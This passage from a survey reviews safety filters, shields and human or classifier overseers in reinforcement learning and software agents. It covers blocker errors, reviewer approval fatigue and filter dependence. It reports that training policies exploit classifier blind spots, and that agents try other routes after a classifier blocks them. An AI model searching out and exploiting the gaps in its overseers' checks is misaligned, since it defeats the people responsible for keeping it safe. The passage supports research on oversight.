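Finally, the same filter must remain in use after training. In the filtered MDP, coasting towards the wall has the same value as the action that replaces it, so training does not teach the policy to stop proposing it. If someone removes the filter, the vehicle may coast into the wall. Phan and colleagues found that policies trained on a backup's substitutes proposed unrecoverable actions in every test run. A different filter that also blocks every unsafe action would keep the vehicle safe, but the policy might no longer be optimal, because its blocked proposals could lead to different substitutes.

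Like the proofs about mentors, this one assumes a fixed rule, so it does not cover a human overseer whose judgement varies.

### Guardian, predictive shields and a shielding library

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses projection with a learner that trains on both old recordings and its own new experience. In the system, called RLPD-GX, a Learner proposes actions in pursuit of reward, and a Guardian projects each proposal onto the actions an external rule permits.

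The Guardian also affects the value estimates. A standard update may give a state a high value because of a next action that the executor would never carry out. RLPD-GX uses *guarded backups*, which count only permitted next actions. Cai and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, repeating these updates converges to a single set of values. The proof assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. A rule that looked only one step ahead would break this assumption in the braking example, because at 2 m from the wall and 8 m/s, even full braking ends in a collision.

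On the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 steps of experience in each of 26 video games, RLPD-GX had a mean score of 3.02, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. RLPD, an earlier method for mixed data, scored 2.07, and the best of the other methods scored 2.69. RLPD-GX's median score over the games was 1.25, compared with 1.23 for that next-best method, so much of its lead in the mean comes from a few very high scores.

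Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that filtering execution is not enough. In the game Qbert, the score fell from 17,464 to 13,867 without the Guardian, and to 13,478 with the Guardian but without guarded backups. In another test, a learner with a filter but ordinary updates improved at first and then collapsed, although it lasted about as long as RLPD-GX before its first violation. These results are compatible with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, because in their filtered MDP a blocked proposal takes on the value of its substitute. RLPD-GX stores only executed actions, so the data never correct the value of a blocked one, and ordinary updates can still rely on that value.

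The Guardian delayed safety violations but did not rule them out, so the results fall short of a "guarantee". In Seaquest, a submarine game, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with the Guardian and 4,156 with a shield based on a trained classifier. These figures are hard to interpret because Cai and colleagues do not spell out the rules they enforced in the games.

Simple filters can also replace an unsafe action with a safe one that is useless for the task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this problem in small grid worlds. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also practises on a model of the environment. After training, the shield checks whether the policy's next few moves are safe. If not, it copies the relevant action values and updates the copy in simulation, correcting unsafe moves. It then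 picks a safe move with a high updated value.

In one test, new obstacles blocked the route the policy had learned. Without a shield, the agent hit them. A shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop" kept the agent safe but left it stuck forever. With the predictive shield and a prediction horizon of one step, the agent reached the goal in about 6% more steps than the shortest path. A two-step horizon cut the excess to about 5% but raised computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step.

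The simple shield did better in a second test, in which a gate opened at the third time step. Stopping at the gate happened to be the best plan, and the predictive shield took about 6% longer. If the gate had stayed shut until step seven or later, going around would have been better. Jin and colleagues show that their shield finds the best safe route if the model is complete, the obstacles stand still and the horizon is long enough. If the obstacles move, the method soon becomes too cautious. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of their grid.

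Most reinforcement-learning researchers work in Python, but the tools that generate shields came from another field and were awkward to connect to it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduces TempestPy, a library that generates a shield and wraps it around a standard training environment. The shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action.

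TempestPy can also allow a small risk. Here, the risk of an action is the probability of an eventual violation if the system takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If there are none, it permits the least risky action. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk can still build up over many steps.

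In a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, agents with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training with only a few violations. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In another grid, where the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, the shielded agent with δ set to zero soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably.

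### What people have to supply

Each design leaves some of the work to its users.

| Design | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|
| Shields of Alshiekh and colleagues | A rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment |
| Filters of Oh and colleagues | A measure of distance from failure and a simulator; for the simulating filter, also a stopping state known to be safe |
| Guardian of Cai and colleagues | A rule that marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden |
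| Predictive shield of Jin and colleagues | A safe fallback controller, a safety model and a set of safe states for each time step |
| TempestPy of Pranger and Könighofer | A model in the PRISM language, a safety property, a risk threshold and a translation from observations to model states |

TempestPy builds the model automatically only for its own family of grid worlds. It also works through the states one by one, which limits it to small problems. The learned filters of Oh and colleagues handled 40 and 72 observed quantities without equations of motion, but they lack part of the formal guarantee and needed a simulator where failures do no harm.

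The safety model must cover every outcome that matters for safety, including measurement errors, but it can leave out everything else. A shield for the water tank can ignore how much energy the heater uses, even though the policy is learning to save energy. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², but projection still assumes 5 m/s². Full braking from the start would stop the vehicle after 8 m. Projection first brakes at 2.4 m/s², which leaves the vehicle 3.2 m from the wall at 5.6 m/s. It now needs 3.9 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 2.4 m/s.

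Alshiekh and colleagues generate their shields from a game. The system wins this game if the environment does something the model excludes, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

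## People and trained classifiers as executors

Nobody can write a complete formal rule for what makes a remark offensive, but most people can recognise an offensive remark. In the interview *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the AI safety researcher gives the example of a chatbot whose replies a person checks before users see them. Saunders adds that checking whether an action is safe is often easier than specifying the best action. When a formal filter can't be written, the executor can therefore be a person, and later a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained on that person's decisions.

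### Human-intervention reinforcement learning

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, turned this idea into a procedure called human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). In HIRL, a catastrophe is any action the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. For example, a car that is still learning may drive too slowly but must never hit a pedestrian.

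The procedure has three phases:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the policy proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the policy receives a penalty in place of the reward. The system stores every state and proposal with a label, "blocked" or "allowed".
2. The game pauses while a neural network, the *blocker*, learns to predict the labels. It gives each proposal a score, and the researchers choose the threshold above which it blocks. They can start with a very low threshold, which stops many harmless actions, and raise it until the policy is able to learn the game.
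3. The blocker takes over from the person, and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker never stops overseeing the policy.

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games. Dying in a video game causes no real harm, so they had to choose which outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, which usually happens when the Coyote touches the bird.

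An overseer can prevent each of these outcomes at the last moment, so the two researchers who served as overseers needed no skill at the games. Many real accidents are harder to stop. Even in ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point can come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle.

The method for replacing a blocked action differed by game. In Pong the substitute was always "up", and in Space Invaders it was the proposed move without the shot. In Road Runner the policy chose again until it picked an action the blocker allowed.

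Without oversight, the policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

A third group of policies received penalties for catastrophes, but nothing blocked their catastrophic actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total reward for an episode, so no reward in an episode could offset a catastrophe. These policies caused far fewer catastrophes than those without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games. They also learned more slowly than the policies under HIRL and ended with lower scores.

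### Why penalties did not last

To find out why such a large penalty failed, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the policy under HIRL still *proposed* to enter the forbidden zone in Pong. One possible cause was chance, because the policy picks its actions at random according to their probabilities. The other was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. They removed each cause in turn, chance by making the policy always take its most probable action and forgetting by setting the learning rate to zero.

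| How the policy picks an action | Learning rate | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness while the policy was still learning raised the rate. Stopping the learning alone cut the rate by three quarters, and doing both brought it to zero, so forgetting was the main cause. A policy that avoids the zone receives no new penalties, so later updates can erase what it learned until it tries the zone again. Even after an ordinary policy had mastered Pong, its probability of a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and 0.3.

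An agent trained with penalties alone causes a catastrophe each time it relapses into a catastrophic action. HIRL blocks the action before it is carried out, but only while the blocker stays in place.

### Finding the blocker's mistakes

The second failure came from the blocker. Policies trained on Road Runner often learn to die at a precise moment, which raises the score because the game then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths stayed rare for most of training.

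After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Videos showed the bird running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. This position looks unlike the rest of the game, and the blocker presumably failed to detect the danger. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting labels, and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

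The lesson applies to any policy that trains against a fixed classifier. Training makes rewarded actions more common, so if the policy finds by chance a high-scoring action that the classifier wrongly allows, it will repeat that action. Training therefore works as a search for the classifier's errors, even if the policy has no information about the classifier. Good results on a sample of old frames offer little reassurance, because the search leads to situations that the sample does not contain.

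Such a search succeeds only if the policy can reach an error and gain reward by exploiting it. In Pong, the same blocker stopped every catastrophe by several other policies, including one previously trained on a version of the game that rewarded entering the forbidden zone. The zone was easy to recognise, and entering it brought no advantage in the normal game. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling when the policy starts to reach new situations.

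### The cost of labels

The person's working time is the time per label, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to see. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s, or about 4.4 hours

The number of observations per catastrophe was small because an untrained policy makes mistakes constantly. A careful policy is safer to watch but supplies far fewer examples of catastrophes. Once the policy had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the researchers had started with a policy this careful, they would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days, of nonstop labelling.

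Space Invaders had a similar problem. The policy learned to stay to the left of the left-hand barrier, where it received no penalties, so the overseer rarely had a chance to label shots at the other two barriers. The researchers estimated that covering those cases would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead.

Other games would take far more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off a ledge, a policy might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch for two and a half years.

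*Trial without Error* proposes several ways to save time. A policy could look for catastrophes early on, perhaps in a simulator, so that the examples come quickly. The person could also take breaks while the policy is in familiar situations and return when it reaches a new one. But the program that decides when to call the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is almost as hard as the blocker's task. If the environment can wait, the program can hold back any unfamiliar action until the person has looked at it.

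### Taking over a robot

Research on physical robots has made human oversight practical in a different way, by making training short enough for one person to supervise all of it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system for tasks such as inserting a memory card or fitting a timing belt. An operator watches the robot and can take control at any step with a 3D mouse. The robot then carries out the operator's action instead of the policy's.

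HIL-SERL trains the policy on the operator's actions, unlike HIRL, which trains a blocker on the operator's verdicts. It puts all steps in one store and also copies the operator's steps into a second, which starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. Each training batch takes half its data from each store, so corrections carry much more weight than their share of the experience. The learning rule is off-policy, so it can use data from both stores.

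The policies reached a 100% success rate on every task, usually after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. An imitation method with a comparable amount of human data averaged 49.7%. Luo and colleagues also tried three tasks with 200 demonstrations but no corrections. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for a car dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a movement that is hard to correct while it is happening.

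The share of steps under human control fell to zero during training. This drop shows that the policy no longer needed help with the task. It does not measure how often the policy proposed dangerous actions, because operators also stepped in when the robot was merely stuck, and a separate controller limited the robot's movements throughout.

Corrections can also distort training. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly using long interventions to finish the task, because this inflates the value estimates and can make training unstable. The estimates probably rise because the situations before the takeover get credit for a success that the policy could not have achieved alone.

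Later systems use the same approach with larger models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *π∗0.6* (2025) uses a robot's own attempts and human interventions to train it to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. This more than doubled hourly output on some of the harder tasks and roughly halved failures, but people still had to judge results, intervene and reset the scene. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) extends the method to a fleet of robots. Operators step in when they think it necessary, and the trainer receives the actions the robots actually carried out.

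A humanoid robot with two hands and many joints is hard to steer, and *ROVE* (2026) reports that people's corrections are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. Treating every correction as expert advice can teach the policy these faults, so *ROVE* learns to estimate how good each piece of experience is.

*BEE* (2026) observes that a person's corrections may be consistent in some directions of movement and variable in others. Its method predicts both the correction and its consistency, and makes the policy follow the correction only in directions where people are consistent. With equal amounts of new data, the method succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods.

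### Programs that take over the routine interventions

In 2026 researchers began to automate the operator's job as well. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate whether the robot is making progress. The system takes over when progress stalls over a longer window rather than after a single low estimate, because a robot often has to pass through awkward positions to finish a task. It then looks up a similar past failure and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it. On five tasks, people controlled 14.6% of the steps, down from 34.3% with HIL-SERL, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

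A model trained in advance has a weakness much like that of the fixed blocker. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, point out that a policy needs different help as it improves. Help prevents repeated failures early on but can later deprive the policy of practice. Their system therefore learns during training whether to leave the policy in control, steer the robot back to a demonstrated path, or run a prepared sequence of movements. It sometimes withholds help for a while to test what the policy can now do alone.

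In tests on five tasks with one robot arm, people controlled 0.77% of the steps, compared with 54.03% with HIL-SERL. The success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%. A program or a person still controlled the robot for 56% of the steps, but on one task the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it learned.

This saves labour more than it improves safety. The program that allocates control learns from the same task reward as the policy, minus a penalty for assistance. If that reward contains an error, both can learn to exploit it, whereas the argument for a separate executor depends on its decisions being independent of the reward. Lin and colleagues keep a human override outside the learned system, and people used it mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states.

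### How carefully people review software agents

A software agent that runs commands on someone's computer often asks for permission first, so ordinary users act as the overseer. Most of these agents are no longer being trained, but evidence from their use still shows how well people judge a long series of proposals.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment, conducted as the company was replacing permission prompts with a classifier in Claude Code, its coding agent. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

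The testers also became less careful. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. Records of real use are harder to interpret, because users approve 97% of permission prompts but most prompts probably concern harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do object when asked about the direction of the work.

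Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect over months, using 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The 400 reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly.

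People may also overestimate how careful they are. In the survey *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers, 67% did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

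Among developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 cases, the approval prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

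Clearer prompts may lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people with no software background a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. The figure in Anthropic's experiment was 13.6%, but the two tasks differ too much for the wording to explain the whole gap. Some of Yan's actions were also fairly harmless. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

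For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model handled safe actions and referred doubtful ones to the person. The model referred all seven excessive actions, and people blocked 53.9% of them. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, mostly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of those they were asked about.

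Asking a person to review more actions can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second guard's reviewer may be approving everything by the three-hundredth request, even though that guard seems stricter. In a system like HIRL, the harm would last, because a blocker trained on tired reviewers' decisions would learn to allow what they allowed.

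A classifier does not tire, but it still makes errors that people can look for. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. As with the corrected labels in Road Runner, the change addressed errors found by one particular search, and a policy that kept training against the classifier could find others.

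Even without further training, an agent can try another route after the classifier blocks an action. Claude Code limits this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The person who then decides may have seen few prompts in the session so far, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

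## What the trainer is told after an override

An override determines which action is carried out, but the policy changes only when the trainer updates it from the record of that step. The record contains the proposed action, the executed action or both, and can also include a flag that marks the override and a penalty that lowers the reward. Depending on what is recorded, the same executor and reward can produce a policy that stops proposing a blocked action or one that keeps proposing it indefinitely.

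### One shortcut and four records

Suppose a delivery robot makes a single choice on each trip. A shortcut through a school playground gives a reward of 10, the long way round gives 6, and waiting gives 0. The reward depends only on the delivery, so the designers add an executor to block the shortcut. When the robot proposes the shortcut, the executor fails to block it with probability m, and otherwise makes the robot wait.

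*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists four ways to record such a step. The records for the robot example are below, with a penalty of 5 in the formats that include one.

| What the trainer credits | Record after a block | Record after a miss | Estimated value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Shortcut, 0 | Shortcut, 10 | 10m |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | Shortcut, −5 | Shortcut, 10 | 15m − 5 |
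| Executed action | Waiting, 0 | Shortcut, 10 | 10 after enough misses, otherwise the starting value |
| Both | Shortcut, −5, and waiting, 0 | Shortcut, 10 | 15m − 5 |

If the trainer credits proposals, the estimate of 10m is exactly what proposing the shortcut earns on average. If the executor misses one shortcut in twenty (m = 0.05), proposing it is worth 0.5, so the policy takes the long way. The policy takes the shortcut only when m exceeds 0.6. The trainer's records contain no sign that the shortcut is dangerous or that anyone blocked it, only that proposing it usually earns nothing. This information is enough when the filter is perfect, because the theorem of Oh and colleagues guarantees that the policy and filter together can still reach the best safe result.

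A penalty of 5 per block raises the threshold to 11/15, or about 0.73. In general, with a penalty of p, the shortcut has the higher expected reward when m exceeds (6 + p)/(10 + p). Raising the threshold to 0.99 requires a penalty of 390. With a penalty that large, if the executor wrongly blocks the long way on more than about 1.5% of attempts, the long way becomes worth less than waiting, and the robot stops delivering anything. The penalty also applies only when the executor catches the shortcut, so the robot still receives the full 10 when the executor misses it.

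Crediting the executed action makes each record describe what actually happened, but it also means that only misses update the shortcut's value. With a step size of 1, a single miss sets that value to 10. The policy then proposes the shortcut on every trip, and each later block only confirms that waiting gives a reward of 0. A smaller step size only delays this. At a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 0, the ninth miss takes the estimate past 6. The miss rate affects how soon this happens but not the value the estimate approaches. If m is 0.01, the robot ends up with an average reward of 0.1 per trip instead of 6, and it crosses the playground about once in every hundred trips.

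If the executor blocks the shortcut every time, the shortcut's estimated value never changes. A starting value of 0 does no harm, since the robot soon learns that the long way yields 6. But designers sometimes start all values high to encourage exploration. At a starting value of 20, the robot proposes the shortcut on every trip, is made to wait each time, and produces no data that could lower the estimate. A neural network can create the same problem by carrying over a high value from similar actions, which may be why the learner of Cai and colleagues did badly without guarded backups.

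Crediting the executed action still makes sense when the policy should learn the substitute, as in HIL-SERL, where the substitute was a skilled operator's movement. Recording both the proposed and the executed action gives some of this benefit, because the trainer learns the value of waiting and the block still counts against the shortcut.

An override flag doesn't change the estimates by itself, but if the log also holds both actions, the trainer can use the flag to build any of the four formats later. Showing the flag to the policy is riskier. If the executor's misses come in streaks, perhaps because its camera is dirty all afternoon, a robot that observes whether the executor stopped its last shortcut could learn to propose the shortcut again right after a miss.

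The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tabulates general methods that replace or project actions. Six of them credit the proposed action and add a penalty, five credit it without a penalty, and two credit the executed action. In the survey's own experiments, adding a penalty improved training.

### Proposals that lead to the same result

So far, the robot has proposed distinct routes. When actions are continuous, a filter can turn a range of proposals into the same executed action, so the trainer loses information even when it credits proposals correctly.

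Suppose the long way has a speed limit of 5 km/h, and the executor reduces any higher speed to 5. Proposals of 6 km/h and 20 km/h then have the same effect and earn the same reward, so the data give the trainer no reason to prefer 6, even though it is closer to the limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). They prove that the true action values are the same for all unsafe proposals that a projection sends to the same point. A policy that improves by following the slope of its value estimates therefore gets no signal to return to the safe range.

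In their illustration, a simulated drone has to balance, and the best action happens to be safe. Without a filter, the policy reaches that action in 50 update steps. When the environment includes a filter that projects unsafe actions onto safe ones, the policy settles on proposing an unsafe action, and the filter's replacement is not the best safe action. An inaccurate value estimate can help here, because its errors may leave some slope where the true values are flat.

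Another approach is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposal. The problem remains, because changing the proposal from 20 to 19 km/h leaves the executed speed at 5, so the calculated slope is again zero. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing harmed this approach more than the other one, but that with a suitable correction this approach could match or beat the other.

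The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the robot's excess speed over a 5 km/h limit, it is 0.01 for proposing 6 km/h and 2.25 for proposing 20 km/h, which restores a gradient for training to follow. This also changes the objective. The policy now maximises reward minus this penalty, and a heavy enough penalty will make it give up some reward to avoid corrections.

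### Probabilities that do not match the data

Training on executed actions causes a further problem for on-policy methods. After an override, the recorded action was chosen by the other party, so the probability the policy gave it is not the probability that it was carried out.

Suppose the robot's policy proposes the shortcut with probability 0.5, the long way with probability 0.4 and waiting with probability 0.1, and the executor overrides every shortcut. The average reward is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. A policy-gradient method typically compares each reward with this average. Trips by the long way earn 3.6 more than the average, and all the others earn 2.4 less. If the policy has one adjustable score per action, the average push on each score is the action's share of the records multiplied by this difference.

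| Action | Push if the trainer credits proposals | Push if it credits executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.5 × (−2.4) = −1.2 | 0 |
| Long way | 0.4 × 3.6 = +1.44 | 0.4 × 3.6 = +1.44 |
| Waiting | 0.1 × (−2.4) = −0.24 | 0.6 × (−2.4) = −1.44 |

When the trainer credits executed actions, it attributes the failed shortcuts entirely to waiting, although the policy seldom chose to wait. The shortcut's score doesn't change, so its probability falls only because the score for the long way rises.

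Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most widely used method of this kind, also stores the probability of each recorded action and uses it to measure how far later updates have moved the policy. If a blocked shortcut is recorded as waiting, the stored probability would be 0.1, but the robot waits on 60% of trips. Importance weights can correct this mismatch if the trainer knows the true probability. With projection, there is usually no formula for that probability, because the filter moves all the unsafe proposals onto the edge of the safe set.

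Crediting the proposed action avoids the calculation. Markgraf and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the policy gradient is correct on average if the trainer combines the result of the executed action with the log-probability of the proposed one. They add that, for a common family of on-policy methods, treating the filter as part of the environment produces the same updates at every step as treating it as part of the policy, given the same starting point.

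Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can use either record, but they still have the problem of the shortcut whose value only misses can change.

### An experiment with 880 agents

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an early large comparison of these choices in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. "Run time assurance" is the aerospace term for a safety filter. They trained ten agents for each of 88 set-ups, 880 in total, because results in reinforcement learning can vary greatly with the random seed. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Half of the comparison used PPO and half used SAC, an off-policy method.

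Hamilton and colleagues ran five training configurations. Two had no filter, and one of those penalized breaking a safety limit. The other three had a filter. One credited the proposed action, another did the same but added a penalty for each intervention, and the third credited the executed action. The researchers also described a sixth configuration, based on the work of Phan and colleagues, but did not run it. It would store the executed action with its real result and the blocked action with an estimated result. For the delivery robot, if that estimate covered only the delivery reward, each block would add a record with a reward of 10 for the shortcut.

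Hamilton and colleagues tested the trained policies with the filter on and off. In the docking tasks, the filter enforces a speed limit that decreases as the spacecraft approaches its target. The results below are for PPO in two dimensions, with a filter that switches to a backup controller when the spacecraft is about to leave a precomputed safe set.

| Training configuration | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Interventions per episode, filter on | Violations per episode, filter off |
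|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Filter, proposed action | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Filter, proposed action and penalty | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action | 0% | 0% | 371 | 18 |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty relied on it to stay under a speed limit. With the filter off, they docked almost as often but broke the limit on about two thirds of their steps, so measuring only docking success would not have revealed this. A penalty of only 0.001 per intervention nearly eliminated these violations.

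PPO did very badly when the executed action was credited. The filter intervened on nearly every step, and without it the episodes lasted 18 steps on average, almost all of them in violation. PPO did badly on the pendulum too, where agents trained on executed actions needed about 28 interventions in 200 steps and lasted only 65 steps on average without the filter. SAC agents trained the same way balanced the pendulum with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the filter kept the PPO agents from exploring. The mismatch in probabilities is another plausible cause, and the experiment does not separate the two. SAC's results in the docking task don't help either, because the rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind and the SAC agents hardly ever docked in any configuration.

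With a different filter, which simulates the backup controller to decide whether an action is safe, agents depended on the filter for docking as well. Agents trained without a penalty docked in 92% of two-dimensional tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. With a penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, however, agents trained with the penalty docked slightly more often without the filter, in 92% of tests compared with 89% with it.

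Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, more often with PPO than with SAC, and that chance plays a large part. A penalty makes dependence less likely. They found that penalising violations without a filter worked best overall, but this is suitable only where violations during training do no harm. If exploration has to be safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty. They did not test how large the penalty should be.

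### Helpful substitutes and the size of the penalty

A better substitute action can make a policy more dependent on the executor, because the policy has less reason to learn to choose well itself. When the executor makes the delivery robot wait instead of taking the shortcut, a policy trained by crediting its proposals has a good reason to choose the long way. If the executor instead sends the robot the long way whenever it blocks the shortcut, proposing the shortcut is worth 10m + 6(1 − m) = 6 + 4m, which is never less than the 6 for the long way. The policy then prefers the shortcut whenever m is above zero, however rare the misses are, and has no reason to prefer either route when m is zero.

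Even a small penalty for each block changes this. With a penalty of p, the long way is better whenever m is below p/(4 + p), so a penalty of 0.1 is enough if the executor misses fewer than about one shortcut in 41. This is consistent with the strong effect of Hamilton and colleagues' tiny penalty, though their task was far more complicated.

In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig varied the size of the penalty in a more demanding test. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the task conflicted with the filter. The filter predicted the drone's path and made the smallest correction that kept it safe. PPO trained on the proposed actions, with a penalty equal to a weight times the squared size of the correction. The highest possible return was 250.

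| Penalty weight | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A weight of 1 gives the best performance with the filter, but the resulting policy performs very badly without it. A weight of 10 lowers the return by less than 2% and removes most of the policy's dependence on the filter, as measured by return, although results without the filter varied widely at that weight. The return measures only how closely the drone follows its path, and even the policies trained with a weight of 10 broke safety limits once the filter was removed.

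Training with the filter was still worthwhile. The drones broke a limit on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for drones trained without it. A drone trained without the filter or any penalties scored 222.1 on its own but 200.2 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added the filter, because it had never learned to fly with the corrections. A policy can therefore perform worse when a filter is added after training, as well as when one is removed.

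Another way to reduce dependence is to withdraw the executor gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested this in six grid worlds where the agent cannot observe its exact state. A shield masked unsafe actions for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then switched it off at once for some agents and, for others, applied it with a probability that fell slowly to zero. After learning, agents that never had a shield averaged 1,023 violations across the six worlds, compared with 502 for agents that lost it suddenly, 5 for agents that lost it gradually and none for agents that kept it.

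Gradual withdrawal lets a few unsafe actions through so that the trainer receives their real results. It therefore requires an environment where those results lower the reward but are tolerable for everyone else. In several of the grid worlds, a collision or a trap reduced the reward by 1,000 points. The playground shortcut instead adds 10 points, so gradually withdrawing the executor there would amount to raising m from 0 to 1, and the robot would switch to the shortcut somewhere past 0.6. Carr and colleagues recommend the method for shields that are stricter than necessary, where an occasional violation is unfortunate but not critical.

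### Two systems from 2026

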